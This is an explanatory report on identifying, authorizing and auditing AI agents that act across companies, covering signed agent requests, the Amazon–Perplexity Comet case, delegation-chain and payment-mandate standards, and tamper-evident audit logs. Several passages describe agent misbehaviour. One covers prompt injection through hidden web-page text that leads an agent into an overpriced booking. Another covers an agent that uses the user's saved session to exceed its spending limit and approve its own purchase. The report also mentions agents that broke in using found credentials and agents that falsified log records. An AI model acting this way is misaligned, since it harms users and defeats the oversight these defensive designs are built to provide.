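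An agent can also be hijacked without any theft. If a web page contains hidden instructions and the assistant's model follows them, the operator's software will sign the resulting requests as usual. Nguyen and Husain's checks had no measurable effect on this attack. The outcome depended on the model. Two models never resisted the attack, and another resisted it 93 percent of the time. A hijacked assistant from a reputable operator may be more dangerous to the agency than an unknown assistant, because the agency is more likely to grant its requests.

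An agent's identity also reveals little about its purpose. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the new identity systems will show a site who is calling but not whether to grant access. An agent comparing fares for a traveller and an agent copying the airline's whole price list for a competitor can begin with identical requests. Web Bot Auth lets an operator include a statement of purpose in the signed headers, but the statement can be false, as it can in Chowdhury's proposal.

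The objection is right about a single request, but identity helps a site judge purpose over many requests. The site can group them by sender and see that one operator's "travel assistant" has requested every fare on every route. If the operator signed a statement of purpose that turns out to be false, the site can also hold the operator to it. For an action that can do damage the first time, such as an expensive booking, the agency still needs the direct limits that Loosemore describes.

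### Agents inside the user's own browser

All of this applies only to agents that sign their requests. A diagram in Loosemore's briefing has the rule "No signature, no entry". A service could enforce that rule on a separate channel for agents, but not on a website that people also visit with ordinary browsers. Meunier and Major argue that a site can't learn anything about the sender from an unsigned request, not even whether it is a person or a program.

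An agent is hardest to identify when it works inside the user's own browser, because the site may receive the same account details, cookies and device information that it would get from the user. Loosemore advises services to treat a signed-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person took the action.

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are fighting in court over an agent that can shop on Amazon. The agent is an optional assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

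Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised its Comet assistant as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity responded that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon accounts. Harvard's JOLT Digest explains that the judge treated customers' consent as separate from Amazon's. Customers had invited the assistant, but Amazon had withdrawn its permission.

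On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, canceled that order. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The court treated the assistant as a tool and found that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to win this claim or a similar one under California law.

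The decision depends on how Comet works. Rijo reports that the court accepted a description in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. If an agent instead ran in its operator's data center and loaded pages from there, a court might decide that the operator was accessing the site.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10. Amazon then filed an amended complaint, and the dispute was still open in late September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's,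 it will undercut a central fact behind the August ruling.

Amazon still has other ways to keep agents out. It can set terms of service for its site, and Constantin reports that it has blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store. Agent companies therefore have a reason not to sign their agents' requests. A signature would let Amazon immediately recognize Comet's assistant, which it has spent a year trying to exclude. Operators are more likely to identify their agents to sites that offer something in return, such as faster access or fewer tests of whether the visitor is human.

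Signing from a user's computer also raises practical problems. If every copy of a browser contained the same private key, somebody could extract it and sign whatever they liked. If every copy had its own key, websites could use the key to recognize each user. Perplexity could avoid both problems by keeping one key on its servers and signing each request there, since the assistant already contacts those servers as it works.

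### What identifiers reveal about people

Flanagan's main concern is that identifiers will let services connect different parts of a person's life. Someone might use one agent to look for a new job without telling their employer, manage a medical condition and find affordable housing. If the agent presented the same personal identifier everywhere, any two services could compare records and find the same person in both. Advertising companies already link people's browsing like this, but requests from agents can reveal more. Visits to several airline sites show an interest in travel, while an agent's instructions might show that the traveller has a certain illness, has a limited budget and is flying to a secret job interview.

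Web Bot Auth can reduce this risk by identifying only the operator. Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or a role instead of a person, and they warn operators against signing information that links a user's activity across sites. If a million people use the same travel assistant, the service it calls learns only that one of them is calling. People who run their own agents get much less protection. In one example from the draft, the directory's address is "agent.alice.example", which names both the operator and the person.

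If requests name only the operator, the agency can't tell a user who makes fraudulent bookings from the assistant's other users, and may end up blocking a million customers because of one. The operator could solve this by giving each user a different random label for every site. The agency could then recognize a returning user and block only that person, while a clinic would receive an unrelated label for the same person. The operator could still link the labels, so users would have to trust it with a complete record of what their agents do.

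A service doesn't always need a label. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm that an agent has authority to do something without knowing who granted it. The agency might accept proof that the agent may spend up to $900 on a flight, and anonymous credentials could let the agency cap requests without identifying the sender. The airline will need a passenger's name for the ticket, but HUMAN Security's figures showed that little agent traffic gets that far. A site could let the user stay anonymous during searches and ask for a name only at booking.

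Even then, the request itself can reveal who the person is. A search for a flight from a small town on a certain morning, with space for a particular medical device, may fit only one traveller. To protect that person, the assistant's operator would have to limit what the agent includes in its requests as well as control which identifier it uses.

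## How can a service check what an outside agent is allowed to do?

An airline that has checked the booking agency's signature knows who is calling, but not whether the agency is allowed to spend a particular traveller's money. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a service should check authority each time an agent tries to act, instead of granting broad access when the agent first connects.

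*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) divides the check into two questions. When a travel agency's agent asks an airline to change a booking, the airline has to check whether the agent may change bookings at all, and whether the traveller it represents has a right to this one. If the airline checks only the first, a customer could get the agent to change a stranger's flight. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it has real authority but uses it for someone who doesn't. Giving the agent all of the traveller's permissions, and no others, would prevent this, but anyone who took over the agent would then control the traveller's whole account.

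### Permission inside one company

Suppose one travel group runs the assistant, the agency and the airline. Under OAuth, the group can run a single authorization server, which issues access tokens. When the assistant presents a token, the airline's software checks that the group's server issued it, that it hasn't expired, and that its permissions, such as "search fares" or "book seats", cover the request.

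If the assistant handed its token to the agency, the agency could do everything the assistant can. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a January 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a safer method. The agency's software sends the token it received to the authorization server and names the service it needs to call. The server returns a new token for that service. The new token can carry fewer permissions and expire sooner, and in one of the standard's examples it lasts one minute.

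Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the traveller, so the airline can't tell the agency from the traveller. Under delegation, the token identifies both and can also list the assistant as an earlier participant.

This list is of little use for deciding what to allow. The standard requires the airline to ignore earlier participants when it makes that decision, and the list doesn't have to include the limits each of them received. Canceling the old token also doesn't cancel the new one unless the company builds that in. A single company can manage these weaknesses because its own server handles every exchange. The server can refuse to issue a token broader than the one it received, and the company can track which tokens came from which.

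### Permission between two companies

An independent airline has no reason to accept tokens from the agency's server. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how to connect the two companies. Their specification is awaiting final editing before the IETF publishes it. The booking would go through four steps:

1. The agency's agent asks the agency's authorization server for a grant, a signed statement addressed to the airline's authorization server.
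2. The agent presents the grant to the airline's server.
3. The airline's server checks the signature with a public key that it already trusts, and issues an access token.
4. The agent uses this token to book the seat.

In a longer chain, these steps repeat at every company boundary. The method suits companies that already have a contract, because the two servers must trust each other beforehand.

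Each server may also add, remove or change information, often for a good reason. The same traveller may be "johndoe" at one company and "doe.john" at the other, or a bank may hide a customer's account type from a payment company that only needs the spending limit. But the airline then sees only the agency's version of the traveller's permission and can't compare it with the original. The agency's server should check that it isn't passing on more authority than it received, and the airline has to trust that it made this check.

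The grant is also vulnerable to theft, because it works for whoever holds it. Schwenkschuster and colleagues acknowledge that most access tokens in use have the same weakness.

### A $480 booking under a $450 limit

Reece's draft, dated August 31, 2026, sets out ten requirements for a system without these weaknesses. It is one person's proposal, and the IETF has not endorsed it. It deliberately leaves the choice of technology open. Reece has a stake in the outcome, having built a system meant to meet all ten and, in July, filed a patent disclosure related to the draft.

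Suppose the traveller allows the assistant to spend $500 on a shorter trip. The assistant holds back $50 for a baggage fee and authorizes the agency to spend $450. If the agency tries to book a $480 seat, the airline must refuse because the price exceeds the agency's limit, even though it is within the $500 the traveller allowed.

A chain of signed statements is one way for the airline to reach that decision on its own:

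| Message | Signed by | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| First delegation | Traveller | The assistant may spend up to $500 |
| Second delegation | Assistant | The agency may spend up to $450 for this traveller |
| Booking request | Agency | Buy this seat for $480 |

The airline checks the signatures and confirms that each signer is the party authorized in the line above. It then checks the amounts. The $450 limit is within the $500 limit, but the $480 price is more than $450, so the airline rejects it. For a longer chain with limits L₁, L₂, … Lₙ, the airline accepts a price p only if L₁ ≥ L₂ ≥ … ≥ Lₙ ≥ p. This is attenuation, the rule that each step may narrow authority but never widen it. If the agency passed on authority for $600 to another agent, the airline would reject the chain because $600 is more than $450. The agency also couldn't change the assistant's $450 to $500 without invalidating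 the assistant's signature.

A price limit is easy to check, but many other permissions aren't. If the traveller allows "a flexible fare", the airline needs to know whether a ticket with a $60 change fee counts. The companies have to agree on what such terms mean before software can check these permissions.

Attenuation also doesn't limit total spending. The assistant could let two agencies spend up to $450 each, and if they booked with different airlines, each airline would see a valid request. To enforce the traveller's $500 limit, someone would have to track the agencies' combined spending.

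Reece also requires the sender to prove that it holds the right key. The assistant's statement would name the agency's public key, and the agency would sign the booking with the matching private key, so someone who copied the statement couldn't use it without that private key.

The traveller's identity must also stay the same along the whole chain, and the airline must be able to check it. Otherwise the agency could use one traveller's $450 to buy a seat for somebody else. The airline should allow an action only if the agent's authority and the traveller's rights both cover it. This rule addresses the problem of the stranger's booking described earlier.

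### Checking without calling the issuer

Reece requires that the airline be able to decide on each request from the signed statements and from keys and cancellation records it has already stored. This is because asking the assistant's operator to confirm every request would take time, stop bookings whenever the operator's server went down, and let the operator learn when and where the agency used the traveller's authority.

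The airline can download an unfamiliar company's key automatically, but it still has to confirm that the key belongs to that company. Reece accepts that no technology removes the need for this first check. After that, the company can sign each new key with the previous one, so the airline doesn't have to repeat the check whenever the company changes keys.

Stored cancellation records are a bigger problem because they go out of date. Suppose the airline downloads a list of cancelled permissions every ten minutes, and the traveller cancels the agent's permission just after a download. At five requests a second, the agent can send 5 × 600 = 3,000 requests before the next download, all with valid signatures and an unbroken chain.

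| Maximum age of the list | Requests that can pass after withdrawal, at five a second | Downloads per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3,000 | 144 |
| 1 minute | 300 | 1,440 |
| 10 seconds | 50 | 8,640 |

These figures hold only if the withdrawal appears on the list immediately. Any delay in publishing it lets more requests through. The harm depends on what the agent requests. An extra 3,000 fare searches may do the airline little harm, but 3,000 requests for customer records could expose a whole database.

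Reece requires the airline to set a maximum age for its list and to refuse requests once the list is older than that. If the list's publisher goes offline for too long, the airline will turn away honest agents too. Reece addresses this by matching the maximum age to the damage a request could do. The airline could accept a ten-minute-old list for a fare search and require a much newer one for a booking.

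Authority that expires after one minute would limit the exposure to 300 requests without any list. But the agent would have to renew it every minute, so an outage at the issuer would soon stop the agent's work.

### Human approval of one booking

For some actions, such as large payments, a company may want a person to decide when the action is requested, even if the agent already has authority to take it. Reece requires that this condition be part of the delegated authority, so that no agent along the chain can remove it. The approval must come from a person, cover the exact action (for a booking, this includes the price, seat and traveller), and be usable only once. A service that doesn't recognize the condition must refuse the action.

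To make an approval work only once, the airline's servers need a shared record of used approvals, just as they do for nonces. Reece requires that only an accepted action use up an approval. If the airline instead marked the approval as used before checking the booking, an attacker could submit the traveller's approval with a price one dollar off. The airline would refuse the booking, and the traveller would have to give another approval. By repeating this, the attacker could keep the traveller from ever completing the booking.

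The approval also can't prove what the traveller understood. A signature can show which text the software was supposed to display, but separate proof is needed that the text reached the screen, and no protocol can show that the traveller read it properly.

Two projects, EMILIA and OASNT, have reported partial success to Reece. Both tie an approval to one exact action and accept it only once, but neither can yet pass the approval condition along the delegation chain. OASNT keeps the condition in the receiving service's own settings. Reece suspects that current token formats can't express it, since two differently designed systems failed at the same point. In the flight example, the traveller could therefore require their approval for any price above $400, but the airline would learn of that requirement only through a separate arrangement.

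### Combining existing standards

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes building on what companies already use. It treats an agent as one more piece of software that needs an identifier, short-lived credentials and permission from an authorization server. For requests between companies, it recommends the grant method described above. The paper's six authors work at identity, security and cloud companies and at OpenAI.

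Their draft also addresses several of Reece's concerns:

- When a request passes between programs inside one company, the company can replace the access token with a transaction token. This fixes details such as the amount, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't use it for a larger payment.
- An authorization server can send an approval request to the user's phone. A click in the agent's own window isn't enough unless the server turns it into a formal grant.
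- Companies can subscribe to one another's security notices. An airline that received a notice of withdrawal within seconds wouldn't have to wait for its next download.

The IETF's working group on software identity, WIMSE, discussed the draft on June 3. According to the minutes, *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer backed the work but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards", and wanted to know which parts could work alone and how they fit together. Another participant asked for the draft to cover chains of several agents. The group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and a working-group version replaced it in September. According to the July text, the phone method doesn't fit approvals in the middle of a task very well.

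This approach would stop the $480 booking if the agency were honest. The agency's server would pass the $450 limit to the airline, which would refuse the higher price. But if the agency's server changed the limit to $500, the airline would have no statement signed by the assistant showing the original limit. Existing standards therefore protect the airline better against thieves and mistakes than against a dishonest partner.

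### Proposals for new credentials

Other drafts would let the airline see the chain itself. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) would add a verifiable record of each delegation to an OAuth token, to stop agents from gaining permissions along the way. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six versions of this chain. Some disclose only part of the path, which would help an agency that doesn't want to reveal its suppliers.

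*A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) compares two newer formats, used together, with the nine requirements in Reece's first version. PEDIGREE records each delegation, and EMILIA records a named person's approval. The comparison treats possession of a key, delegated authority and human approval as separate inputs, so a service that refuses a request can tell which one is missing.

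The two camps overlap. Aaron Parecki of Okta helped write both the Kasselman draft and the delegation-chain proposal, which extends OAuth tokens instead of replacing them. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton (2026) of Anthropic adapts the Kasselman framework for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The airline would set up trust once with the platform's issuer for a given customer, then accept the agents that the issuer vouches for. This saves work, but the airline still depends on the information the issuer provides.

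Two companies with a contract can start with existing standards, since each can sue the other for misstating an agent's limits. A signed chain is more useful when the airline has no contract with the assistant's operator and little reason to trust the agency. It is harder to introduce, because the chain breaks if any company in the middle doesn't support the format.

### Signed payment mandates

In card payments, merchants, issuers and payment networks don't routinely tell one another what a consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the technical body responsible for chip card specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework that would let them find out. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, writes that today's systems assume a person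 is present at checkout.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate covers how the user pays for it. The company Eco explains that in version 0.2, a user who will be away signs open mandates in advance. These contain constraints, such as the allowed merchants and acceptable items, instead of a finished order. When the user is present, the merchant checks that the order in the mandate matches the one it created, and the company that supplies the payment credential verifies the Payment Mandate. Both sides get receipts that they can use as evidence in a dispute.

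A mandate carries the user's signed terms to the businesses that must respect them. If the traveller's mandate capped the price at $500, the agency couldn't raise the cap to $600. But a mandate that contained only the traveller's cap would allow the $480 booking. To enforce the assistant's $450 limit, the airline would also need a signed statement from the assistant.

Mandates cover purchases, so they wouldn't help a hospital decide whether an outside agent may read a patient's file. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that AP2 is designed to work with, mandates apply only if the business and the agent's platform both support them. FIDO working groups are still standardizing AP2, so its details may change.

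### When someone manipulates an authorized agent

A valid chain of authority doesn't guarantee that an agent will make good decisions. Suppose the traveller asks for the cheapest flight, which costs $260, but the agency's agent reads a web page with hidden text telling it to choose a $449 ticket, and it does. The agency is authorized to spend up to $450, the traveller is the right one, and every signature is valid, so the airline sells the ticket. Reece leaves this attack, known as prompt injection, outside the scope of the draft.

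Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused-deputy problem, because the author of the web page has no authority over the traveller's money but can use the agent's authority. Checking both the agent's authority and the traveller's rights can stop the agent from changing a stranger's booking, but not from making a bad purchase for the traveller it represents.

One response is to keep credentials away from the AI model. Kasselman and colleagues make this a firm rule, so that hidden instructions can't make the model reveal a key. Bu (2026), on the working group's mailing list, recommends separating the planning model from the component that uses the credentials. That component would follow its own narrower rules, such as refusing to buy from unapproved sellers, even if someone had manipulated the planner. This works for rules that someone can write in advance, but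 a component that only checks sellers and prices will still approve the $449 ticket.

Surapani and colleagues also propose that authorization depend on where the agent's instructions came from. The agent could make a purchase that the traveller requested, but not one prompted by text on a web page. The agency could try this because it can record what its agent reads, but the airline can't because it sees only the finished request.

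The airline's best protections are narrow limits and human approval. The $450 limit caps the loss on that ticket. A traveller who has to approve the exact booking may notice the price, but may not know that a $260 ticket was available.

### When an agent has another way in

An agent can also ignore its delegated authority and use other credentials. Suppose the assistant runs in a browser where the traveller is signed in to the airline's website. The traveller has told it to spend no more than $500, but the saved session lets it buy a $900 ticket with a stored card. The assistant doesn't present the signed limit, so the airline never sees it. Researchers call this access ambient authority. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got similar access from credentials they found online.

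All ten of Reece's requirements assume that the agent can act only through the delegated authority. Without that assumption, a valid delegation chain shows what authority the agent presented, but not that the agent stayed within it. This weakens human approval most, because an agent using the traveller's own account may be able to click the approval button itself. If a service can't rule out other ways for the agent to act, Reece recommends recording whether the delegation governed the action as "indeterminate".

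The agent's operator can remove the problem by running the agent in an environment with no saved passwords, sessions or keys. This is practical for an agent in a data center, but an assistant inside the traveller's browser is useful partly because it can use accounts the traveller is already logged in to.

The airline could instead bar agents from using ordinary customer sessions, but it would have to recognize the agents first. The dispute over Perplexity's Comet showed how difficult that is when an agent works through the user's own browser. A more reliable option is to require a passkey, a sign-in key that the user unlocks on a device, for every purchase above a certain amount. The airline wouldn't need to know whether a person or an agent had filled in the form. If the passkey were on the traveller's phone, an assistant on the laptop couldn't complete the $900 purchase alone, though it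 could still read the traveller's past bookings and personal details.

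## Can logs kept by several organizations show what happened?

Authorization checks happen before an agent acts, and some bad bookings will pass them. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) uses a disputed booking to show why ordinary logs fall short. A traveller asks an assistant for a cheap flight, without naming a price limit, and receives a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The assistant ordered the ticket from a booking agency's agent, which ordered it from an airline's agent. The traveller wants a refund, but each company blames another, and the traveller can't tell which one made the mistake.

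To find out, an auditor has to compare what each company received with what it passed on:

| Traveller asked for | Assistant ordered | Agency ordered | Airline issued | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fare | Business class | Business class | Business class | Assistant |
| Cheap fare | Cheapest economy seat | Business class | Business class | Agency |
| Cheap fare | Cheapest economy seat | Cheapest economy seat | Business class | Airline |

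Real cases can be less clear. The assistant might have ordered "the best-value seat", and the agency took that to mean a discounted business-class seat. The airline might have replied that economy was sold out, and the auditor would then also need the airline's seat data from that minute to check. Or the traveller might have clicked "approve" on a screen that mentioned business class in small print. The records can show where the request changed, but someone still has to decide who should pay. Flanagan considers liability questions like this perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents.

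### Four kinds of record and a shared identifier

In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, no central observer watches the whole booking. Each party records its own part, using four types of audit record:

| Record | What it contains | Example from the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents | The traveller asks for a cheap flight |
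| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and with what limits | The assistant lets the agency book one seat |
| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do, and what caused it | The traveller approves the payment |
| Action | What happened where a request took effect | The airline issues the ticket |

The third type is included because an agent's permissions can change during a task. By replaying these records in order, an auditor can work out what the agency was allowed to do when it bought the ticket. Many existing logs would record only that a payment went through, without linking it to an approval.

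A trace identifier connects the records. The assistant's software could create one, such as "trace-abc", when the traveller makes the request. It would send the identifier to the agency in a message header or access token, and the agency would send it on to the airline. Each record contains this identifier, its own event number and the number of the event that led to it (its parent event). It also names the agent that acted and the person it acted for. The auditor can then collect every record marked "trace-abc" and work backwards from the ticket to the traveller's request, even if the three companies' clocks show different times.

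Parent numbers can also reveal a missing record. If the airline's record lists an order from the agency as its parent and the agency can't produce that order, the auditor knows what is missing and who should have it. But if the agency drops the identifier or starts a new one, the auditor can no longer trace the airline's records back to the traveller.

Honest companies can also break the trail. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which one company uses cookies or API keys (fixed codes that identify a piece of software) instead of OAuth. An assistant that books through the airline's ordinary website could also break the trail, because the airline may record only a customer's visit. Agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face would have no reason to send an identifier, so this design is better suited to settling disputes between cooperating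 companies than to tracing intruders.

The assistant's own app probably records the traveller's request for a cheap flight, so a company that may be at fault holds the best evidence of what the traveller wanted. Kühlewind and Birkholz expect users to give instructions in a form that others can verify. The traveller's phone could make the request verifiable by signing it and keeping a copy.

The records are meant for use after the event. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave open whether a company could also use them to stop a booking in progress. The records are also useful only if someone reads them, as OpenAI's delay in finding the Medicare breach showed.

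### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Log entries are weak evidence if the log's owner can edit them unnoticed. A hash chain makes editing easier to detect by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so h₀ is a fixed starting value. The third hash, h₃, therefore depends on the first three records.

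Suppose the agency caused the error and later changes the second entry in its log to blame the assistant. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64-character hashes.

| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Record after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant asks for flights to Tokyo | 4f1a | Assistant asks for flights to Tokyo | 4f1a |
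| 2 | Assistant orders the cheapest economy seat | 92c7 | Assistant orders a business-class seat | d03e |
| 3 | Agency orders a business-class seat | 6b58 | Agency orders a business-class seat | 17f9 |

If the agency edits the record but leaves the old hashes in place, an auditor who recalculates the second one gets d03e instead of 92c7 and knows that something is wrong. If the agency also recalculates the second and third hashes, the log is consistent throughout, and the auditor can't detect the change from the log alone.

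Someone outside the agency can catch this only if they kept the original final hash, 6b58. The agency could send its latest hash to the assistant's operator with every reply. If it sent one only every hour, it could still rewrite any entries added since the last hash it sent. An outside copy also reveals deletions from the end of the log. If the agency deleted the third entry, the chain would still be valid and end at 92c7, and only someone who had seen 6b58 would know that an entry was missing.

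A transparency log, an append-only record that accepts signed statements and returns a receipt for each, can hold these outside copies. Ideally, an independent organization runs it. Certificate Transparency, which helps expose wrongly issued website certificates, already uses such logs. Transparency logs usually arrange hashes in a tree instead of a single chain, so an auditor can confirm that one entry is among a million by checking about 20 hashes. With a chain, the auditor might have to recalculate all the later entries.

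Kühlewind and Birkholz make the transparency log optional. Companies that use one should register important records before the records leave their own systems, or as soon as a network connection allows. A dishonest log operator could show different histories to different people. Companies that need protection against this can register the same records with several logs and compare them.

### False entries and missing ones

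A hash chain preserves whatever the agency writes, including false entries. If the agency records a business-class order when the assistant's economy order arrives, it never has to change the entry, and every hash will be correct. The agency could also leave the order out and link the third entry directly to the first. The hashes will still be valid if the agency calculates them that way from the start.

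The agent may falsify a record even if its operator is honest, as METR found in some transcripts from the July break-in. An attacker might also reach the log through the agent. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four enforced their file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming messages. If such an agent can change the log, an attacker who takes it over may be able to alter a record before anyone hashes it. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore separate the store from the agent.

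Attestation, the design's other optional part, attaches signed evidence of which software was running, and how it was configured, when a record was made. The evidence can be as weak as the agent's own signature or as strong as an outside verifier's assessment of the machine. If the agency can show that an approved logging program produced the second entry, the auditor has more reason to believe it. But the agency could still send some messages without using that program, and attestation can't show whether the agent's model interpreted the order correctly.

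Another way to catch false entries is to have both sides sign the same account of a message. Kühlewind and Birkholz instead rely on comparing records that each side makes separately. When these disagree, the auditor may have no way to tell which one is right. A countersigned receipt would work like this:

1. The assistant's software signs an order for the cheapest economy seat and sends it to the agency.
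2. The agency's software checks the signature and returns a signed receipt containing the order's hash and the time.
3. The assistant's software checks the receipt, adds its own signature and sends back a copy.

If the agency then logs a business-class order, its own signature on the economy order's hash contradicts the log. The assistant's operator can't pretend it ordered something else either. It also becomes harder for the agency to leave an order out of its log, because the assistant holds proof that the order arrived. A second receipt, between the agency and the airline, would show what the agency ordered, and the two receipts together would show which line of the first table applies. The auditor must also know whose keys signed the receipts. Certificates like those in Agent Trust Infrastructure could establish this.

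The agency can avoid creating this evidence by not sending a receipt. The assistant could treat the order as failed and book with another agency, but the first agency might book the seat anyway, and the traveller would have two tickets. The assistant's software could also leave out the last signature. Any direct exchange of signatures has this weakness, because one side has to send its signature first. A neutral service could collect both signatures and release them together, but it would add cost and delay to every order.

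Receipts also cover only the messages between companies. The auditor could use them to prove that the agency changed an economy order to business class, but not to determine whether its model made a mistake, followed hidden instructions on a web page, or favored the seat with the higher commission. For that, the auditor would need the agency's internal records.

Suppose the agency and the airline agree to claim falsely that economy was sold out, and they sign matching records of a conversation that never took place. All the signatures and hashes are valid. The assistant's receipt still proves that it ordered an economy seat, but the traveller needs outside evidence to disprove the excuse, such as an economy ticket that another customer bought for the same flight an hour later.

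A transparency log would at least force the two companies to agree on the lie before they registered their records at the time of the booking, because they couldn't replace those records after the traveller complained. Few companies would plan a fraud around one ticket, but some might around thousands, for instance to push travellers toward expensive seats. If the assistant's operator also colluded, the traveller would have little evidence except a personal copy of the request. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture doesn't solve the problem of all the operators colluding, or of a service refusing to record what happened.

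### Where should the records be kept?

The companies could send their records to one central store, keep them in separate stores, or exchange them in-band, over the connection their agents already use.

| Arrangement | Cost | Whom the auditor must trust | Who can see private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central store | One shared system to build, but a single place to search | The organization running the store | That organization, and anyone who breaks in |
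| Separate stores | Little new equipment, but slow investigations | Each company, to keep its records and hand them over | Each company sees its own records until a dispute |
| In-band exchange | No separate channel, but both sides store copies | Each company, because it runs its own agent's store | Each company's direct partners |

A central store is the most convenient for an auditor. The US stock market has a large one, the Consolidated Audit Trail. A central store of agent traffic would contain travellers' prompts and the commercial dealings of competing companies, so a single break-in could expose all of it.

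With separate stores, the auditor in the flight dispute would have to approach three companies, which might use different formats and delete records on different schedules. A company that expects to lose the dispute has a reason to delay handing over its records. Registering hashes with a transparency log would stop it from altering them undetected, but a deleted record can't be recovered from its hash, so a contract or law would have to require the company to keep the original.

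In-band exchange gives each company a copy of its partner's records before any dispute starts. If the agency immediately sends its record of the order to the assistant's operator, the agency can't secretly change that record later. But the operator won't receive the airline's records unless the agency passes them along. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that this arrangement places more trust in the companies. It is also hard to reconcile with another part of their draft, which argues that accountability requires an independent auditing service.

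The records can contain a lot of private information. If a traveller mentioned a medical appointment to explain why they need a refundable ticket, the interaction record would include it. Pirch and colleagues point out that an agent's intermediate messages can contain sensitive data that never appears in its visible reply, so a full record may reveal more than the user saw.

Companies can reduce this risk by registering only a hash of each record and keeping the text themselves. As with a passport number, though, someone could guess a short record and check the guess against its hash. Companies can prevent this by adding a long, secret random value to each record before hashing it. The entry in the transparency log still shows that something happened at a particular time.

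The trace identifier and the information sent with it can also reveal trade secrets. They can show the airline who took part in earlier steps, roughly how large the task was and how it branched. The airline might learn which assistants bring the agency its customers and offer them a better deal directly. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that people already use similar tracing data to profile accounts and scout systems for attack.

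They suggest that, before a request leaves its systems, a company could replace the list of earlier participants with a code that only it can translate. This would protect the agency's business relationships, but the auditor would then need the agency's help to connect the airline's records to the traveller, and the agency may be the company at fault. Encrypting the identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them avoids this problem. The airline would store a code it couldn't read, and the auditor could later match it with the codes in the other companies' logs. The companies would have to agree on an auditor before anything went wrong, which is realistic for members of a booking marketplace but much less so for companies with no existing relationship.

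Separate stores combined with countersigned receipts and an independent transparency log look like the best compromise for disputes like the flight booking. The auditor could check the important messages without any organization holding everyone's data. Flanagan observes that nobody in such a transaction necessarily needs all the information about it. A central store is easier to justify when a regulator has to search for patterns across many companies.

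### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, last updated on September 7, 2026, is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted as a standard. The field names in its sample records are placeholders.

The two had already tried to start a working group. In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a "Birds of a Feather" session, where participants discuss whether a topic deserves its own group. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). It listed several existing standards the group could build on, including OAuth, formats for attestation and transparency logs, and a web standard for tracing requests, but the common format for audit records would be new. According to the charter in Kühlewind's mailing-list message, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*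 (2026), the group would also extend existing protocols to carry audit information and write advice on deployment.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session on July 6, and the document's public history gives no reason. Three of the five such sessions at the IETF's Vienna meeting later that month concerned how AI agents communicate and coordinate, according to its summary, so it wasn't avoiding the subject. The decision doesn't show that reviewers had rejected the technical design.

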